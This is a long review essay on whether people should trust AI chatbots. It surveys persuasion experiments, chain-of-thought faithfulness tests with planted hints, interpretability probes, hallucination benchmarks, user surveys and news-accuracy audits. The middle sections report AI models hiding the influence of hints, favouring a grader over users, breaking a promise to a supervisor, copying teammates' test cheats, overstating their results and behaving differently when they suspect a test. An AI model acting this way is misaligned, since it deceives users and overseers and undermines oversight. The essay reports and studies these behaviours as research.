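The evidence suggests that chatbots have much less political influence than the experiments on open persuasion implied. Political conversations with chatbots are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, in which only about 0.5% concerned elections or voting. They also chose an issue on which people's minds should be fairly easy to change, so they would expect even smaller effects on a more divisive one.

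Even a small effect can matter. If the estimate of one point is right, a company that reached a million voters could move about 10,000 of them, enough to decide a close election. A company could also go further than the researchers, who changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to be discreet. It could train a model to be more persuasive or choose slanted sources for it to search. The participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which may have made them more careful than ordinary customers.

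The result is much less reassuring about Schneier's example of a chatbot that recommends hotels for a commission. The covert chatbot in the experiment struggled because hardly anyone asked it about basic income, whereas users ask a travel assistant for hotels, and each request gives it a chance to steer them. The assistant also doesn't need to change a settled opinion, since most people have no prior view about which of two unfamiliar hotels is better. And it can influence a decision the user is about to make, before any effect has time to fade.

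Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect political manipulation by giving a chatbot the same prompts repeatedly and checking whether its answers change. The same method could work for hotels, but the outsiders would need to know which hotels had paid.

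## Tests of the models

Researchers can detect a hidden sponsor by changing one detail of a prompt and comparing the answers. They use the same method to test whether a model's stated reasons match what influenced its answer, and whose wishes it follows when different parties want different things.

### Can a model's reasons be believed?

Many current models write out their working before they answer. If this text, called a chain of thought, were a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, people could read it to see what an opaque system was doing, and the argument from opacity would lose much of its force. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their method works roughly like this:

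1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its chain of thought admits that the hint played a part.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the model admits using the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. After further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

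Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit and Young's judge accepted a broader range of admissions, and the model may have changed between the two tests. Even on the same transcripts, two ways of judging gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. A single faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the details of the test.

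The kind of hint also mattered. Models admitted using a hint 79% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% when it was an expert's opinion, and 36% when it was a statement that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Ordinary users' conversations often contain opinions and earlier answers, the kinds of hint that models admitted using less often, and rarely contain stolen answer keys.

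Many users also read only the final answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. These figures are rough, because a keyword can appear without an admission that the hint had an influence, but the gap is large. A user who wants to know what influenced a model would do better to read its chain of thought, if the company shows it.

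The newest follow-up gives developers some reassurance. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions each model could usually answer correctly without help. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in data attached to the question, while a complex hint gave a rule for working out that answer. For example, the rule might number the letters from A = 0, add X and D, and take the remainder after dividing by four. This gives 23 + 3 = 26, with remainder 2, which corresponds to option C.

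All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and often didn't mention them. The effect was largest in GPT-5.5, which chose the hinted option without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that option when there was no hint. With complex hints, this concealed influence mostly disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always acknowledged them.

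This is probably because most models can't do such a calculation without writing it down. They may also be less likely to follow a hint once they have spelled it out, and the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations. Either way, reading a chain of thought should work best for catching behaviour that takes complicated planning, which includes much of what safety researchers fear most. It offers less protection against a slanted hotel recommendation, because putting the sponsor's hotel first takes no calculation.

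Dhoot and colleagues also studied how concealment arises in training by comparing published versions of a model called OLMo 3 from successive stages. After training on examples of good answers, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and openly followed the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it followed hints less often (15% of the time, down from 19%) but concealed doing so more often (in 57% of those cases, up from 43%). In some transcripts, it reworked its argument until it arrived at the hinted answer. These results cover only one family of models, but they fit the concern that training on preferences rewards answers that read well.

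In these tests, the hint was part of the question, but an agent may instead come across something influential in an email or document. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and the models received it either in the user's message or through a tool.

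Every model was less likely to state that it was tailoring its answer when the evidence came through a tool, and when it had to infer the user's views from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably eliminate this difference. However, each question had two sides, so some answers must have matched the user's views by coincidence, and in those cases the model had no tailoring to disclose. If models paid less attention to evidence that came through a tool, that could also explain part of the difference. Still, when someone connects an assistant to their email, its political opinions may be influenced by what it found there, even if its reasoning never mentions the emails.

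*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also reason unfaithfully on standard test questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For instance, it might agree that one river is longer than another, then agree that the first is shorter.

### What researchers can see inside a model

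A model's account of itself can be wrong even when it has no hint to conceal. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. The false explanation does no harm when the sum is right, but if the sum were wrong, a user who believed the explanation would look for the wrong kind of mistake, such as a forgotten carry.

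The researchers found more troubling cases on harder problems. When they asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to the hinted result.

Tracing a computation this way is laborious. Anthropic said in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of what happened inside the model, even on short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words. An easier method is to train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether a particular thing is happening. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports that probes could predict whether a model would use a hint before the model had written any reasoning.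 The probes did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought.

Developers now use such methods on commercial models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, review Anthropic's findings about Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found internal signs that the model was taking account of a grader, the program that scores its work, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, and the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is better evidence than a probe's reading alone because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

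Researchers can now use interpretability to detect some specific influences that a model leaves out of its reasoning, and can sometimes confirm them by intervention. They can't fully explain why a model gave a particular long answer, or certify that it has no hidden aims. A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect, so a clean result doesn't rule out other influences or aims.

It can also be hard to tell what a probe is responding to. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on models that had answered questions with an answer key in view and were then asked whether they would have given the same answers without it. The probes were better at spotting false replies when the model's earlier reasoning was left in the transcript. But that reasoning mentioned the key in nearly all the deceptive cases and only 60–74% of the honest ones, so the probes may have been responding to those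 mentions as well as to the deception. Outsiders also can't run a probe on a commercial chatbot unless the company gives them access to its internal activity.

### How often do models guess?

Anthropic's research on Claude's internal workings also bears on Pritchard's claim that generative AI is indifferent to truth. The researchers found a mechanism that makes the model decline to answer by default. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, switches it off. When asked about an unknown "Michael Batkin", the model answered that it didn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, it answered that Batkin plays chess. The model can also make up an answer without this intervention when it recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person.

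If a mechanism responds to familiarity, whether the model answers depends partly on what it has learned, even though the mechanism doesn't amount to a concern for truth. If this is right, developers should be able to make models guess less, and differences between current models suggest that some developers have.

The best-known measure of guessing comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models must answer from memory, without a search engine, and the instructions tell them that it is better to decline than to be wrong. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal product to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong, while "I'm not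 certain" counts as declining. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The formula doesn't include correct answers, so the rate measures what a model does on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. A model that declined every question would score 0%, the best possible score.

The results for autumn 2026 vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4%, while the firm reported 59% in November for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 51% to 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models have started guessing more.

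GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is the share of the questions it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly, not the share of all its answers that are false. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so it gets about 12% of all the questions wrong. Those 12 points are more than half of the 21 that it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate is about 57%, even though it has the highest net score of any model. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with two invented models that have the same hallucination rates as Argon and Astra but made-up accuracy.

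| Model, per 1,000 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 13% |
| Invented cautious model | 400 | 24 | 576 | 4% | 6% |
| Invented bold model | 500 | 295 | 205 | 59% | 37% |

Fable and the bold model have nearly the same hallucination rate, but when they do give an answer, the bold model's is almost three times as likely to be false. Fable gives 390 more correct answers than the cautious model and 96 more wrong ones, so the cautious model is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a correct one does good. That is plausible for someone looking up a drug interaction, but not for someone writing a pub quiz.

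People who can't check a model's answers have a further reason to prefer a model that declines to guess. When it declines, they know to look elsewhere for the answer, whereas a fluent guess gives them no sign that it might be wrong.

The questions are deliberately hard and the models can't look anything up, so none of these figures is an error rate for everyday use. A chatbot with a search engine may do much better on the same questions, although it can misread what it finds.

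### Whose wishes do models follow?

A model can be accurate and still not serve the person using it. The best-known early example is Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing system that Meta presented in 2022 and had tried to make largely honest towards the people it negotiated with. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2024) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a plan to attack England and then promised to protect England. Cicero showed that a system could win people's confidence and betray it. But deceit is a normal part of Diplomacy, and the players were Cicero's rivals, not customers who relied on it, so the example provides little evidence about whether today's assistants do this to their users.

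Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a more general way a model's loyalty can go wrong. Developers train models with graders, and a model might learn to seek high scores from the grader instead of doing what its users or developers want. This is hard to detect because a model with either aim behaves the same way whenever the grader rewards what people want.

The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The choice makes no difference to how the code runs. The researchers then subtracted the rate at which the second copy used single quotation marks from the rate at which the first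 did. If the first copy's rate were 80% and the second's 30%, the model would favour the grader by 50 percentage points. A negative result would mean that it favoured users.

It is important that the two preferences conflict, because if the documents had described only the grader's taste, a loyal model might have followed it on the assumption that users shared it. The researchers also tried their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method mostly identified the right party, though less reliably when the model was supposed to please users.

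They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On average, the later versions favoured the grader more strongly. When the documents described a conflict between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. This time the documents described the grader as rewarding either completed tasks or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. An early version of the model broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completed tasks, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

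The late version could therefore keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it predicted would earn reward. In this test, people could rely on its honesty only when the grader rewarded honesty. Training that directly rewards cheating seems to make this worse. In a version of GPT-OSS-120B that outside researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

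The assistants people use now may not behave like the late version of o3. It came from a single training run of a model that is no longer new, without the safety training that developers normally add, and most of the tasks were short pieces of programming. Training on the invented documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. The result is best read as evidence of what reward-based training can produce if nothing counteracts it.

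### Cheating in company

A model that behaves well alone may behave badly among other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

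Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

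Warnings were more effective if the system hadn't already accepted a cheat. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The agents may have treated acceptance as permission to cheat. When 68 agents worked alone with instructions that said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence in their instructions. A teammate's cheat also showed agents a way to pass, which may explain why many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

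The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

These results limit Baron's argument that experience of a system is a good enough basis for relying on it, because the experience has to come from circumstances like those in which people will use the system. A company that tested a coding agent on its own and found that it cheated 7% of the time would badly underestimate how much cheating might happen in a team. But all the experiments involved programming, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show how often such an outbreak would start without one.

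Agents can also mislead the people they work for when they report their results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated what they had done. For a manager who reads only the write-up, the overstatement is worse than the failure, because with an honest report they would have known to look for another method. The finding doesn't show that the models meant to mislead anyone. People also exaggerate their results, sometimes without realising it, and models learn from many confident research papers.

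### Testing for hidden sponsors

None of these experiments involved a commission, which is the example that worries Schneier. Their methods could be combined to test whether a commission changes what a model recommends. Suppose researchers give a travel assistant the same 200 requests twice, with hidden instructions that hotel A pays a commission the first time and hotel B the second. If the assistant recommends A for 140 requests when A pays and for 80 when B pays, changing the sponsor lowered A's share of recommendations by 30 percentage points. The hotel's quality can't explain the difference, because it is the same both times.

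The researchers could then use Chen and colleagues' method to check how often the assistant discloses the commission when its recommendation changes. They should check the final answer and the chain of thought separately, since Young found that models often mention an influence in one but not the other. They should also try supplying the information through a tool, such as one that returns a list of hotels with paid entries. Gema and colleagues' results give some reason to expect less disclosure when the information comes through a tool, although they studied users' own preferences rather than payments.

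Such a test would show how a model responds to a sponsor's instructions, but not whether a particular company gives it any, because outsiders can't change the hidden instructions of a commercial product. A model that followed a commercial instruction would be serving the business that deployed it, so a bad result might reflect as much on that business as on the model.

### From tests to ordinary use

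Many of these tests are contrived, which can make models look worse than they are. The reported rates often cover only cases in which something has already gone wrong. In Young's experiment, models failed to admit using a hint in about 30% of the cases in which it had changed their answer. Most written hints didn't change the answer, so across all of them, about 10% led to a changed answer with no admission. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, we would have to multiply that figure by the share of questions that contain a misleading hint, which nobody knows.

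Tests can also make models look better than they are, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and submitted the code that the user would prefer. Gema and colleagues found signs that a model suspected an evaluation in up to 14% of transcripts in one condition, though the figure was below 5% for most models. If a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, the result doesn't show how it will treat a customer. This possibility somewhat supports METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

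Comparisons should carry over to ordinary use better than percentages do. It is reasonable to expect a company's agents to be influenced by what other agents get away with, but not to expect 94% of them to cheat or 87% of an assistant's promises to fail. Tests are more informative when they closely resemble the real product, including its hidden instructions, its tools and the other agents it works with. Vaid recommends that developers let agents see one another's graded work during evaluations, and Epoch AI's project already resembled a job that someone might really give an agent.

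### Is it betrayal?

The late version of o3 comes closer to betrayal than any calendar or climbing rope. It broke an explicit promise to a supervisor, the kind of failure that Hawley's account of trust emphasises. In one transcript, the model's reasoning described what it was about to do as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor".

That sentence seems to prove an intention, but it comes from a chain of thought, and the tests of faithfulness show that a chain of thought does not always accurately explain why a model acts. Højmark and colleagues also chose the transcript because it was striking. Their comparison between the two sets of documents is better evidence because it relies on the model's behavior rather than its description of itself.

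The comparison shows a fairly consistent tendency to follow the grader's preferences, whatever they are. Vaid's agents seem to have a much less settled aim. The same model usually followed the rule or usually broke it, depending on what was in a shared file. If a person's honesty varied that much with the last thing they had read, their friends would probably call them suggestible before they called them treacherous. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a particular kind of task, not as a fixed trait.

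These tests therefore don't establish enough about the models to justify the word "betrayal". It is safer to say that a model acted against the interests of the person relying on it, because that describes only its behaviour. That person mainly needs to know where such failures are likely. A merely inaccurate model may fail anywhere, but one that has learned to please a grader is most likely to fail where the grader can't tell good work from bad, and the user may not be able to tell either.

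The word "betrayal" fits companies better than it fits models. Suppose a developer learns from tests like these that its assistant sometimes prioritizes passing a check over following the user's instructions, but keeps advertising it as being on the user's side. Customers could call that a betrayal without first settling whether the software intended anything, because the company knows what it has promised and chooses what to disclose.

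## Surveys of users and checks of answers

Tests of models alone can't show whether people trust AI too much or too little, because that also depends on what people believe, what they do with the answers, and how accurate those answers are in ordinary use. Researchers have mostly studied these separately.

The largest survey comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped fund it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither, yet 66% said they used AI regularly.

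One reason for the gap is that people had more confidence in AI's skill than in its safety. While 65% agreed that AI systems give accurate and helpful output, only 52% agreed that they are safe and ethically sound. Gillespie and colleagues also counted willingness to share personal data as part of trust, so someone who likes a chatbot's answers but wouldn't show it their medical records could be classed as wary.

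Trust was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%). It reached 79% in Nigeria and was lowest in Finland and Japan (25–28%). Some of this difference may come from the sample. The researchers matched it to each country's adults by age, gender and region where they could, but people answered online and half had a university education. Such a sample probably includes too many people who are comfortable with technology, especially in poorer countries.

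Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Countries within a region can also differ widely. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of Japanese respondents felt worried about AI and 37% excited, while in China 43% felt worried and over 80% excited.

### Why worry and use rise together

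Gillespie and colleagues had asked similar questions in 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two years later, more people were using AI at work, but fewer trusted it.

| In 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| People willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| People who see AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
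| People worried about AI | 49% | 62% |

Gillespie and colleagues think that people learned about AI's limits, including hallucinations, by using it. If so, some of the lost trust was misplaced, and losing it was an improvement. But the meaning of "AI" may also have changed. Before ChatGPT, people might have associated it with film recommendations or voice assistants, which they may trust as much as ever.

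Many people also took up AI for reasons other than enthusiasm. The share of employees who said their organisation used it rose from 34% to 71%, and in the latest survey almost half were concerned about being left behind if they didn't use it at work. If reluctant employees start using chatbots because everyone else does, they add to the figures for both use and worry. This can happen even though, at any one time, people who trust AI more tend to use it more.

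People's worries may also have little to do with what they use AI for. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone with this concern can still ask a chatbot to shorten a letter, since the danger doesn't make the letter any worse and one person's refusal to use AI would hardly reduce the danger.

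### Unchecked answers at work

Two-thirds of employees who use AI at work told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This includes 24% who had done so only rarely and 42% who had done so sometimes or more often. Over half (56%) said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and 48% said they had uploaded company information, such as sales or customer records, to a public AI tool. Some people probably didn't admit to these things, even though the survey was anonymous.

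It is sometimes reasonable not to check an answer. For example, an employee who asks for ten possible presentation titles can see at a glance whether any of them will do. The survey didn't record what was at stake each time or whether the unchecked answers were right, so it can't show how many of the decisions not to check were unwise.

The survey gives some reason to think that trust reduces checking. Employees who trusted AI more were less likely to engage critically with it, even after the researchers allowed for their knowledge of AI and several other factors. Employees who knew more about AI tended to engage with it more critically. However, people who used to check often and found few errors might now trust AI more and check it less, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish them from people who never checked.

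### What one question leaves out

The survey question "How willing are you to trust AI?" combines several questions. In a review for *Nature Reviews Psychology*, Everett and colleagues distinguish people's judgement of whether a system is trustworthy, their willingness to rely on it, and what they actually do. One person might say they are unwilling because they think chatbots are inaccurate, and another because they think chatbots are accurate but the companies behind them are greedy. A third might say they are unwilling and still follow a chatbot's advice.

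Some people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. Others are influenced by AI more than their stated opinion would suggest. Everett and colleagues describe a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. Surveys may therefore underestimate how much AI affects people who say they distrust it.

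The answer also depends on which AI people have in mind. In the Melbourne survey, 52% were willing to trust AI in healthcare, 44% generative AI, and 42% AI used in human resources. The reasons for trust also vary. According to a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, people's overall trust in Google Maps depended more on how well they thought it performed, while their trust in autonomous killer drones depended more on whether they thought the drones were moral.

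The ranking of countries by trust can change with the method. Everett and colleagues report a review of more than 500 studies in which Spain had the lowest average trust of any country, below Japan. In the Melbourne survey, Spain was among the most trusting of the advanced economies, with over half willing to trust AI, and Japan was near the bottom. The two results may not conflict, because the studies in the review covered many kinds of system and measured trust in many ways. But neither is a good basis for saying that the Spanish in general trust AI too little or too much.

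Some answers may be mainly about institutions rather than AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of trust was people's view of institutions, such as whether existing laws are adequate and whether organisations will use AI in the public interest. This gives some support to the reductive account, on which people who say they trust AI are really talking about those who make and govern it.

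### What people complain about

People who write about AI without a researcher's prompting choose which reasons to give for trusting or distrusting it. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues collected 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Paid annotators labelled a sample, five to a post, and language models then labelled the rest. Of the posts, 31% expressed trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither.

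The table shows how often several reasons for distrust came up. The last column covers only the human-labelled sample and counts a reason only if most of the relevant annotators chose it.

| Reason for distrust | Share of distrustful posts (models' labels) | Per 100 posts citing unreliability (models' labels) | Per 100 posts citing unreliability (people's labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 88% | 100 | 100 |
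| Incompetence | 66% | 75 | 82 |
| Opacity | 38% | 43 | 17 |
| Deception | 37% | 42 | 23 |
| Malevolence | 16% | 18 | 9 |

By both counts, people distrusted AI mainly because it didn't work well. The figures for the other three reasons are much less certain. The models often disagreed with the annotators about them, and opacity and malevolence, relative to unreliability, came up less than half as often in the strict human count as in the other count.

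The labels also don't quite match the philosophers' concerns. Pessianzadeh and colleagues defined opacity as a lack of transparency about data, which is about secrecy, not complexity. They counted hallucinations as deception, so a post complaining about an invented reference could count even if the poster didn't think anyone had meant to mislead them. Malevolence, the belief that AI has harmful intentions, comes closest to a fear of betrayal and was the least common reason.

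Most disappointed users seem to see AI as a bad tool rather than a false friend. In one post that annotators labelled as distrustful, a user complains that GPT-4 has stopped following simple instructions, much as people complain about faulty machines. But complaints are poor evidence of how often deception happens, because people who don't realise that a company has slanted a recommendation won't post about it.

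Reddit's AI forums also attract people who are unusually interested in the subject. Trust was more common than distrust in posts that seemed to come from software developers, academics or business leaders, but the reverse was true of posts that seemed to come from the general public. A study of the same size on a forum for nurses or lorry drivers might well have found more distrust.

### Why a chatbot can feel safe

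*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used generative AI for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, the participants wrote diary entries after their conversations. Most shared transcripts, and all gave an interview.

All 24 participants mentioned convenience. One wrote that the chatbot is "there whenever I'm in trouble", and participants generally had fewer social and privacy concerns about using it than about turning to other people. Their trust grew as personalised replies made the chatbot seem familiar, and because they felt in control of the conversation. They also had fairly nuanced ideas of what generative AI is, so they weren't simply mistaking it for a person.

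In the transcripts, however, the chatbots' language was consistently personal, positive and persuasive. Volpato and colleagues think this encouraged trust but made it harder for people to remember that they were talking to a machine trained to converse. Users may therefore be least likely to apply what they know about AI during an upsetting conversation, when they need it most.

Most participants were young and lived in British cities, and the researchers excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health. People who had tried a chatbot and found it useless wouldn't have qualified either. The study can help explain how trust develops among people who keep using chatbots, but not how many people trust them this way or whether the support helps them.

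Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) offer a more general explanation of why these systems feel safe. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Michigan working paper, they argue that people may judge a chatbot by the rules they use for other people. Those rules probably developed in small groups whose members knew one another. Today people extend them to strangers, partly because it feels insulting to withhold trust from someone who is behaving politely, as chatbots nearly always do.

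People also have other evidence about a human expert. In research that Carson and colleagues review, reputation and closeness best predicted whether people trust someone. A patient can ask friends about a doctor, and the profession can take away the doctor's licence. A financial adviser who earns a commission on certain shares has to disclose it. A chatbot can create a sense of closeness within minutes, but its user usually has much less of this other evidence, so the feeling of safety comes from closeness, the easiest cue to produce.

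The argument is persuasive, but it draws on existing research and the paper doesn't test it. Carson and colleagues conclude that people should approach generative AI with "hopeful skepticism" and check anything important. They also say checking is hard because these systems keep no link to their sources, though this is less true now that many chatbots search the web and cite pages.

### How accurate are answers about the news?

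The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC examined the accuracy of AI assistants' answers, including their citations. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They assessed 2,709 answers from the free or consumer versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

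The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. These two figures add up to 51%, which is six points more than 45%, so at least 6% of answers must have had both problems.

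The 45% figure therefore overstates how often AI gets the news wrong, since an answer can be true and still credit the wrong broadcaster. That mistake matters to the broadcaster and to anyone who wants to check the answer, but it may do no harm to a reader who only wants to know who won an election. The 20% figure is closer to what most people mean by getting the news wrong, and it is still high for a source that people use instead of a newspaper.

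Gemini did much worse than the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged roughly 35%. The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% in its own earlier study to 37%.

The judges were professionals who know the news well, but they worked for organisations that compete with AI companies for readers. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the audit in July 2026, when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they are a reason to want similar results from someone with less at stake. Developers have also replaced the models since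 the audit, so the figures are a poor guide to today's error rates.

More recent checks have had mixed results. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

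On the other hand, Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories. A reader who checked each fact in such an answer would find nothing wrong. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a chatbot benchmark by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Its title suggests that an answer can change from one day to the next, which recalls Magnus's doubts about track records.

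More people are getting news from chatbots. Advanced Television cites the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, in which 10% of respondents used them for news. The figure in the previous year's edition was 7%, according to the EBU. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a higher figure from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, perhaps because Ofcom's question covered more kinds of AI.

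Few of these readers seem to check the answers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Suppose this quarter checked every answer and caught every error, and the rest checked nothing. If 200 of 1,000 news answers had major accuracy problems, as in the audit, about 150 of them would go unnoticed. The real number could be higher, since people who sometimes click don't always do so, or lower, since some errors are obvious and newer models may make fewer.

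### Too much trust or too little?

In the surveys, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, and in the audit, 55% of answers had no significant issue. The closeness of these figures doesn't show that the public's trust is well calibrated, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of answers. Even if everyone trusted exactly 55% of answers, they might be trusting the wrong ones.

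Some people who use AI at work and for news seem to trust it too much. Many employees say they have made mistakes because of AI, and many readers accept its answers without looking at the sources. There is also some evidence that people can trust it too little. If NPR and NewsGuard's results hold for a particular rumour about the war in Ukraine, people who look it up with a search engine because chatbots hallucinate may be more likely to believe Russian propaganda than people who ask a chatbot.

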